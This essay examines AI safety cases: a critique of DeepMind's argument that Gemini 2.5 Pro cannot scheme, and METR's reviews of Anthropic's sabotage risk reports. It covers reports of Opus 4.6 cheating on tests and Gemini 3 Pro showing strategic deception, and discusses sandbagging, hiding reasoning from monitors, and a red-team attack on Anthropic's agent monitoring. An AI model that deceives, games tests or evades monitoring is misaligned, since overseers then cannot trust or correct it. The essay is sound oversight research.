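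Following Leveson, the reviewers approached the safety case "trying to show that the assured system is not safe to deploy", which they call a powerful way to counter the authors' confirmation bias. After some background reading, each reviewer read the paper alone and wrote down doubts. Then two reviewers each checked the logic of one branch and criticised the other's findings, while others modelled the system, listed routes to harm, weighed the evidence and built counter-cases.

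The whole team read DeepMind's argument before anyone began listing routes to harm, which was not ideal. The reviewers themselves advise others to work out routes to harm independently, so that the developer's view does not influence them, and the fault-tree experiments suggest this is good advice. The team still found some routes that DeepMind's argument left out.

### What the claim covered

The reviewers first tried to establish exactly what DeepMind was claiming but could not, because the paper did not define "severe harm". Elsewhere DeepMind had described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide the threshold. The reviewers set their own threshold at a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

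It was also unclear which system the claim covered, since "AI model" could mean the language model alone or the model together with the memory, tools and other software that let it act. The reviewers drew a diagram of eleven components, including the people who assign and approve work, and concluded that DeepMind had tested only the language model. That conclusion may be a little harsh, because Google ran the same tests on Gemini 3 Pro with extra software that helped it plan and reflect, and may have done something similar for the earlier model. But these tests do not reproduce the permissions, monitoring and human approval that would surround a model in use at Google.

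The setting was just as vague. DeepMind said the argument applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or anywhere in Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Gmail. The imaginary infusion pump's safety case at least specified a hospital ward. A Google manager could not tell from DeepMind's claim whether it covered an AI agent working on Android.

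DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months. The reviewers wanted measurable conditions under which the conclusion would lapse sooner, because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities in question. An AI agent that understands its situation and plans well is also more useful to customers.

The reviewers then looked for ways an AI could cause severe harm without stealth or situational awareness, and found several that begin with a human mistake. A safety researcher might set up a test environment with too many privileges and an open internet connection. An engineer might approve an AI coding assistant's change that later brings down a cloud service used by hospitals and airlines.

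The reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded its main claim broadly on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. In that case, these accidents count against the claim even if they have nothing to do with scheming. If DeepMind meant only scheming, it needs to narrow the claim, and readers should not treat it as a general assurance that the model is safe to use.

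### CrowdStrike, Knight Capital and ordinary oversight

The comparison with employees depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as support for this premise. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph saying that oversight had worked in the past. They looked for cases where it had failed.

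On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code, which sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases a bad change got through the company's ordinary controls without anyone having to hide it.

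Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it does not qualify as an example. The CrowdStrike outage does qualify, and it refutes the premise as DeepMind wrote it. But both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind could restate the premise to cover only deliberate harm. Software companies release enormous numbers of updates, so one disastrous update does not show how likely an employee would be to cause a disaster on purpose.

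The reviewers mention a more relevant case only in an appendix. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion because a trader had deliberately concealed unauthorised positions. DeepMind might answer that he was one of the rare people with "top human-level stealth". Nobody can settle that without a precise definition of the term, and the reviewers found none in the paper.

The support for the situational awareness requirement was also thin. DeepMind cited two works, but according to Barrett and colleagues, it left out that one of them also discusses ways a misaligned model could go wrong without any situational awareness. They concluded that the literature shows that situational awareness is relevant to safety and is a matter of degree, but not that a "basic" level is the minimum for severe harm.

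### What the tests could establish

For the second branch, two of the reviewers rated how strongly the test results supported each claim, using a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks. | Moderate |
| It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment. | Weak |
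| It does not reliably show the aware behaviour that DeepMind measured. | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment. | Weak |

The safety case needs at least one of the claims rated weak.

The best reason for the low ratings is that the tests overlap. Nine of the eleven awareness tests are variations on one task, in which the model has to realise that it must change a configuration file. The reviewers think there are only about three distinct tests. Nine versions of one task provide less evidence than nine different tasks would. A model could also fail them because it gives up too easily or uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation well. Most of the tests take place in a single session, so they don't measure what a model might learn about its surroundings over weeks of use.

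The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests were informative. They were inconsistent about two others, which they treated as almost uninformative in their detailed assessment but counted as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in one of their counter-cases.

To reach these ratings, the two reviewers asked the question that Assurance 2.0 adds, which is how likely the same results would be if the claim were false. They published no probabilities because they considered the figures too subjective. They said that the exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". This is plausible because DeepMind could act on the finding that nine tests repeat one task, but could not tell from the label "weak" what to fix.

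### Three counter-cases

The team also built three counter-cases. In each, they challenge something DeepMind's conclusion depends on, but they don't argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

- **The tests.** The model might have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but, according to the reviewers, did nothing to reduce it. The tests also observe behaviour, while the claim is about what the model is unable to do.
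- **Human oversight.** DeepMind did not describe who would check the model's work or who could stop it. AI systems also differ from employees. They work faster, they can produce more than people have time to review, and many copies can share the same fault.
- **The organisation.** Tests of a product do not show that the company will control later updates, keep its oversight in place or let safety staff block a release. Aviation and the nuclear industry require evidence about such things as well.

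The counter-case about oversight makes good use of DeepMind's own results. In one DeepMind test, models swayed people's decisions undetected between 35 and 56 percent of the time. A safety case that relies on human judgement has to address this result.

One of the counter-case's objections to tests is less helpful, because it applies to every AI model whose developer relies on them and not specifically to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers point out that systems capable of severe harm often need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by testing behaviour alone. They are right, since even under ideal conditions it would take about three billion trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident of meeting that standard. The objection still gives DeepMind a reason to look for other kinds of evidence.

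### What DeepMind had already noticed

The reviewers published a list of 20 defeaters and marked ten as already raised by DeepMind. For example, DeepMind had noted that an AI agent might act too fast for human oversight, and that commercial pressure might lead a company to oversee AI less strictly than it oversees people. The other ten include the complaint that a pass mark was arbitrary, though DeepMind had already called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

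DeepMind's researchers therefore knew about the weaknesses in their argument. The reviewers object that DeepMind said its conclusion would hold for the near future without estimating the risks from these defeaters or explaining why those risks were acceptable. The defeaters therefore remained open and could not be counted as residual doubts.

Five of the ten new defeaters concern the difference between the model that DeepMind tested and the larger system its staff would use. For example, the rest of that system might supply information that DeepMind assumed the model would have to work out for itself. DeepMind's own doubts were mostly about the quality of its tests and the comparison with employees. The outside reviewers seem to have added most by questioning where DeepMind had drawn the boundary of the system. We would expect this if authors mainly look for doubts about claims they have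 already made.

### How much the method contributed

Barrett and colleagues conclude that Assurance 2.0 enabled them to find important problems. This is hard to judge because, by their own account, many of the doubts they later developed were already evident when the six reviewers first read the paper separately, at least once they combined their lists. All six could already see that the safety case was incomplete, and reviewers with more experience in AI, AI testing and safety assurance noticed more problems.

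The team had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before the first reading, so it was not a pure test of common sense, but it took only a small part of the three months. The reviewers say that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the safety case early because of problems they found almost immediately, and asked for what was missing. Instead, they spent much of their time reconstructing a system description and a list of hazards that DeepMind may already have had.

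The structured work also lost some things. At the end of the project the team went back to its first notes and found several significant points that nobody had developed:

- The safety case considers whether the model is able to scheme, but not whether it is inclined to.
- It treats that ability as all or nothing, although a model could have it in part.
- A model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
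- DeepMind presents an argument about inability, yet relies on human oversight, which is an argument about control.

The last point looks at least as important as many that the team did pursue. If the conclusion depends on oversight, a change in how Google supervises the model could invalidate that conclusion even if the model doesn't change.

No second team reviewed the paper without Assurance 2.0, or assessed it neutrally instead of attacking it. It is therefore unclear how much of what the review found came from the method, the hostile aim or simply six well-informed people reading carefully. The reviewers could have partly answered this with little extra work by publishing how many of the final defeaters were on the first lists and how many people had found each one.

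The reviewers also had a stake in the result, because they set out partly to show that Assurance 2.0 could be applied successfully to an AI safety case, and Bloomfield had helped create it. Their adversarial aim guarded against going too easy on DeepMind, but it did not stop them from overrating their own method.

Finally, the review consisted almost entirely of written analysis. DeepMind had released its tests to the public, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a commercial product, so the team could probably have run some of the tests. For instance, the team could have checked whether the model did better on the awareness tests when given the relevant facts about its surroundings, but the review reports no such experiment. Its most important objection, that the results may not carry over to the deployed system, is a strong reason for doubt, but nobody yet knows how large the effect is.

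### What the reviewers recommended

Most of the recommendations for developers follow from what the team lacked. A developer should say which decision the safety case supports, define the system and its setting, and supply a hazard log with an argument that it is complete. It should name the parts of the argument it considers weakest and say what would make the conclusion invalid. The developer should also disclose the existence of any confidential evidence and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access.

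The strongest form of review, in their view, would let outsiders run tests, read records of what the model did and watch how the monitoring works in practice. This matters more than the advice on presentation, because reviewers with access to the system might learn something that DeepMind doesn't know, whereas a clearer document only helps them find more faults in the document.

The reviewers also recommend that a safety case supporting a deployment decision name the company as its author, rather than individual employees. The company then takes responsibility, and criticism is less personal. This might help a little, since people defend positions they have publicly taken, although the staff who wrote the argument would still know it was theirs.

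The reviewers worried that publishing criticism might discourage companies from sharing safety cases. That risk is real, because a company can avoid such criticism by publishing nothing. The reviewers praised DeepMind's paper as unusually explicit about its own weaknesses and said that most of the gaps reflected the state of the field.

### Whether anything changed

The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. The dates suggest that the published version did not affect the first release. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched the model in late March 2025 without a safety report, which critics said broke its public commitments. DeepMind's paper did not appear until May, though the team may have finished some of the work earlier. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, the company's policy on severe risks,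 still described its approach to misalignment as exploratory and gave no explicit rules for accepting the risk.

Two months later, Google used the argument to interpret a worrying result. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google reported that the model had solved three of the eleven situational awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests. Its experts decided that severe harm from the deception was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough in either area. The reviewers later rated the evidence for the same inference about Gemini 2.5 Pro as weak.

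DeepMind appears not to have published a reply to the review or a revised safety case. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe two years of work by DeepMind's main team on AI safety and alignment. They mention the stealth and awareness tests but not the review. They also describe newer tests that use situations from real deployments to see whether a model would choose sabotage. These tests bear on the neglected question of inclination.

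Other changes at Google match the reviewers' concerns. Google DeepMind says it is monitoring the reasoning and actions of its Gemini 4 Argon model for signs of misalignment, and isolates and seals test environments before high-risk evaluations. The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on deliberate underperformance. None of this shows that the review had any influence, because DeepMind was already working on monitoring and had itself raised the problem of underperformance in 2025.

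The review has had no documented corrective or defensive effect on DeepMind. It produced a longer list of hazards and a good case for a narrower claim, but both appear only in the reviewers' paper. Outside readers did learn how far to trust the original argument.

The review probably came too late to have a corrective effect. It is dated 27 April 2026, eleven months after DeepMind's paper. DeepMind had expected its conclusion to hold for four months, a period that ended in September 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro had been out since that November. Even if DeepMind had accepted every finding, it no longer had a decision to make about deploying Gemini 2.5 Pro.

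The findings still matter for later models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the date on the review, defines "internal deployment" as release to Google employees only, which clears up one of the reviewers' questions. It also sets a level of stealth and situational awareness at which Google will assess the risk of misalignment and add safeguards if necessary. If a model stays below this level and all the others in the framework, Google will treat its risk as acceptable. The framework links this level to "significant" harm, one step below "severe", but does not specify how much harm either word means.

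## METR's reviews of Anthropic and the review rules AI companies set themselves

The team that attacked Google DeepMind's safety case worked from a published paper and had little contact with its authors. The evaluator METR has had much more help from Anthropic in reviewing the company's arguments. METR's staff read unpublished passages, questioned Anthropic about them and, in one exercise, attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring. Anthropic read METR's reviews before they were published, and it could have blocked publication of the two from 2026.

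METR reviewed documents that Anthropic calls risk reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company might later take on. The report is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one. They assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison its successors' training data. They concluded that the risk from Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible.

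### The 2025 pilot

On 20 August 2025, Anthropic sent METR a draft sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already on the market. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company also supplied the passages it planned to redact, sample data from its alignment tests and a draft critique by an internal team. The report's argument rested on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

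METR accepted the first claim and mostly accepted the other two. It mainly objected that hiding a bad motive might not be a complex task. If training had taught the model never to mention such a motive, the model could act on one without writing down anything incriminating. METR also thought the model might recognise tests and behave better in them. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

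The most useful result came from a questionnaire in which METR asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. Several were about how the company had trained the model's written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may stop writing them down, and people who monitor its reasoning will miss them. Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. As at BlackBerry QNX, a specific question led the company to find something it could have found by itself.

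METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into one model than another, so the review still depended a good deal on the company's honesty.

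An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original objections, though some in the published version were new.

### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

METR began its second review on 11 February 2026, a few days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR says it saw the five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's report now made four general claims.

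| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. | Agree |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment. | Uncertain |
| The model's limits make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards. | Agree, with significant issues in the reasoning |

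METR's doubt about the third claim weakens the second. An assessment that finds no dangerous goals is reassuring only if it would probably have found them if they existed. Assurance 2.0 applies the same test to all evidence. METR gave only qualified agreement on three of the report's eight routes to catastrophe because the case against them relied on that assessment.

Unlike the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, METR had its own evidence. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR did not use identical methods to detect cheating in the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 percent of runs. METR inferred that the alignment assessment could have missed other bad behaviour as well, though cheating on a test is very different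 from planning a catastrophe.

METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and the company returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. In one of the significant objections, METR said Anthropic's argument treated reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as the main source of dangerous goals, although other stages of training might also produce them. In the other, METR said Anthropic should state which abilities a model would need for sabotage, preferably in a form that a test could disprove. METR (2026) published both versions of its review, so outsiders can see which objections it dropped.

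One condition of Anthropic's 2025 conclusion was that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. METR wanted this condition in the new report too, but it was still missing on 3 March. Adding it would have corrected the claim by narrowing it.

In the correspondence, Anthropic also told METR that its own tests of how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological issues and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

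METR agreed overall that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence existed only because Anthropic had released the model before the review, so a reviewer asked to approve the release beforehand would not have had it.

### Testing the monitoring

Later that March, METR (2026) described a different kind of challenge, in which one of its staff, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security that Anthropic uses for AI agents inside the company. He had substantial access to the systems and could question the staff who ran them. He found several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims of the Opus 4.6 report. Some have since been fixed.

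This exercise had the clearest corrective effect of METR's work with Anthropic, since it changed the safeguards. It was also the only one where the challenger examined the system rather than an argument about it. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a member of Anthropic's staff initiated the exercise, so the company apparently wanted to find the weaknesses. A less willing company might not have given Rein the access he needed.

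### A survey of sixteen employees

The third review concerned one section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). In it, the company argues that there is very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

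METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what this summary left out. Five people had initially given more worrying answers: three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, and said afterwards that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model. METR criticised the company for following up only on answers that pointed to danger, even though people can misread a question in either direction.

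The survey's wording leaned the same way. Its title named the safety threshold that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1 percent, so ticking it did not mean an employee thought the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting people enter any figure.

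One of the five had never given a negative answer. Anthropic told METR this in correspondence and said the person had clearly been answering a different question, but METR pointed out that the company could not then count the answer as a no. Although METR had good access as an outside reviewer and was already suspicious of this survey, it had made a similar mistake. Its March review repeated the company's account that all five had changed their answers, and METR learned otherwise only by asking more about the follow-up.

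METR also objected that ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction. Anthropic's July 2026 policy covers dramatic acceleration as well as full automation, though METR's objection may not have influenced this.

METR (2026) published its verdict in May. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating an important field, suggested that the model was not capable enough. It would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the report. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the survey. By the test used for the other cases, that correction is a defensive effect, although it would leave readers better informed.

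METR did not reject Anthropic's conclusion in any of the three reviews, and none of the reviews is known to have delayed or changed a deployment. Some of Anthropic's safeguards improved after Rein's exercise, and the company's written arguments became more accurate and probably more careful.

### Critics inside the company

Anthropic also has its own internal critics, the Alignment Stress-Testing Team. For the pilot, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, who had not written the report, reviewed it. Anthropic (2025) gave the team all the redacted text, asked it whether the redactions were appropriate, and made some changes in response to the reviews. Anthropic then released the internal review under the reviewers' names, alongside METR's.

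Publishing the review is a useful safeguard because a reviewer who goes easy on a colleague does so in public. QinetiQ's reviewers didn't face that kind of public scrutiny when they endorsed the Nimrod safety case. But Ziegler and Hubinger worked for the company whose models they were assessing.

For later reports, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, requires internal feedback that looks for gaps and weak methods. The feedback goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and then to the board. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. These rules make it harder for managers to claim they never heard an objection, but the chief executive and the officer can still overrule it.

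Critics need protection because they may have to disagree with their employers. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. OpenAI said the reason was a breach of trust over sensitive information, not safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. They also fear that the company's communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement.

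### Who chooses the reviewer, and who can say no

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusion. Both conditions must hold. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers the company selects. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone who works there.

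The rules on timing are weaker. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report first, then share it with the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week after that and have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic says it will try to schedule the outside review before the board's, but for now it may come after the main decision. Risk reports appear only every three to six months, and a model released just after one report's cut-off date could be in use for about seven months before the next report covers it. Anthropic must publish its own analysis sooner if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, but the policy does not require outside review of that analysis.

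The policy does improve on METR's earlier terms. During the two reviews in 2026, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. It never used the veto and asked for only one small change, to protect confidential details about training. Under the policy, reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. METR's pilot assessment of several AI companies in early 2026 also gave them no right to approve publication, though METR said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

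In August 2026 Anthropic published its second risk report under the policy and raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Neither *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), nor The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the Trust had asked for an outside review. The higher rating seems a good occasion for the Trust to request one.

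OpenAI puts its review earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and treats full safety cases as a goal. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Internal deployment matters because an AI agent inside a company may have access to code and computers that no customer could reach.

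The company still decides what happens after an objection. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject them under the oversight of a board committee. This arrangement may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI has also started a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols cover on-site work, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and how to settle disputes.

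Google DeepMind also decides internally. Under its September 2025 framework, a corporate governance body must judge the safety case adequate before a model that has reached a critical capability level can be generally released. Google may use outside evaluators but does not have to. Models that stay below every capability level in the 2026 version may never need a safety case, so reviewers may have nothing to challenge.

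Laws add a little to the rules companies set themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act. The Californian law, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors but does not require them to use any. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further by calling for independent outside evaluation before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

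| Rule | Who chooses the reviewer | When | Can the reviewer stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's outside review | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | After executives approve the report | No, but it can publish criticism |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | OpenAI | Before staff use and again before release | Under the 2025 framework, only if the company's leaders agree |
| Google DeepMind's safety case review | Google | Before general release, if a model reaches a critical level | Yes, but the reviewer is a Google body |
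| California's 2025 law | The developer, if it wants one | No set time | No |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Before release, with exceptions | No, although the European Commission can restrict a model under the Act |

Nothing in the table gives an outside reviewer the power that HSE has over an offshore platform, and HSE does not depend on an oil company to appoint it. Even the Trust, the most independent body in Anthropic's arrangements, can order a review of a risk report but has no general power under the policy to reject the report. The policy requires approval from the Trust and the board only when the company's reasons for going ahead depend heavily on the risk that other developers would create anyway.

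OpenAI has announced its support for two Californian bills that could lead to more outside assessors. SB 813 would create an infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. Such standards could help, but they may not be enough, since the railway auditors whom Major Holden described also had standards. Anthropic already commissions a third-party review of its compliance about once a year, but the review is designed to check whether the company followed its main procedures, not to assess the substantive results.

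### Effects on a company's thinking

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that writing safety cases harms a company's thinking. This extends Leveson's objection from a document's author to the author's colleagues. If a company needs an argument that its model is safe, its staff may begin to choose tests and interpret results with that argument in mind. Managers would then hear mostly from advocates, even when nobody had set out to persuade them.

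METR's correspondence with Anthropic allows a small check on this, because it revealed three factual errors in the company's evidence. Two of them, about training pressure and the survey count, made the models look safer. The third, in the flawed experiments on suspicious side tasks, made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous. This split is not evidence of bias, since at least two of three errors would favour safety half the time if each were equally likely to go either way. The survey's design is better evidence for Greenblatt's view, because its title, table and follow-up all favoured the answer Anthropic expected. METR had no reason to think the follow-ups put strong pressure on the five employees, but it had seen only summaries of them.

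Anthropic's policy partly answers the criticism by promising significant effort to investigate the case for risk and inviting criticism before executives decide. A stronger reply is that companies will make these decisions whether or not they write down their reasons. METR could criticise the survey only because Anthropic had published a conclusion and agreed to show its questions. However, Anthropic ran the survey to rule out that a threshold had been crossed, so the need for a safety argument probably did affect how it asked the questions. The sensible response is to keep the written argument, since dropping it would only hide the problem, and have someone who does not need a favourable answer design the survey.

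### Arguments for finished models

Feakins, Habli and Morgan object, on different grounds, that AI safety cases justify systems which developers have already finished. All three of METR's reviews fit this description, because Anthropic had released every model they covered before METR began the official review. People had been using Opus 4.6 for three months when METR published its verdict on the employee survey. Tetlock's experiments also suggest that engineers who have committed to a conclusion tend to answer criticism with better justifications.

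A late review may still improve the next model. After the pilot, METR reported that Anthropic had suggested steps to avoid unnecessary training pressure on the reasoning of future models. Both sides also intended the reports' conclusions to cover some later models. But this works only if successive models are alike, and METR thought the changes from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 were plausibly too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one.

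Nobody can measure some of a model's abilities until the model exists, which limits how closely AI developers can copy industries that assess a design on paper. But developers settle a good deal before training ends, including which behaviour they reward, how they will monitor the model and what it can reach on the company's network. They could defend those choices to a critic while they are still easy to change. OpenAI's proposal to require documents before a training run continues would create an opportunity for this. The challenge would be independent only if OpenAI let outside reviewers in before training ended, which is earlier than METR started on any of Anthropic's reports.
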